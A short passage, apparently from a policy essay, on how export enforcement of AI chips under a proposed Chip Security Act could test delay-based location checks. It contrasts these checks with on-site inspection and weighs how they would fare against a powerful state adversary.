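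Export enforcement could provide some of the missing practice. Avellar and Grunewald class the delay-based location check as new but not invasive, whereas they class on-site inspection as established but invasive. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department chooses the delay check, American officials would learn how often it fails at compliant sites and how smugglers try to beat it. They would learn less about an opponent that owns the network, employs the chip designers and can spend billions of dollars on one attack. To test the equipment against such an opponent, rival states would have to let each other's engineers try to break it before either state relied on it.
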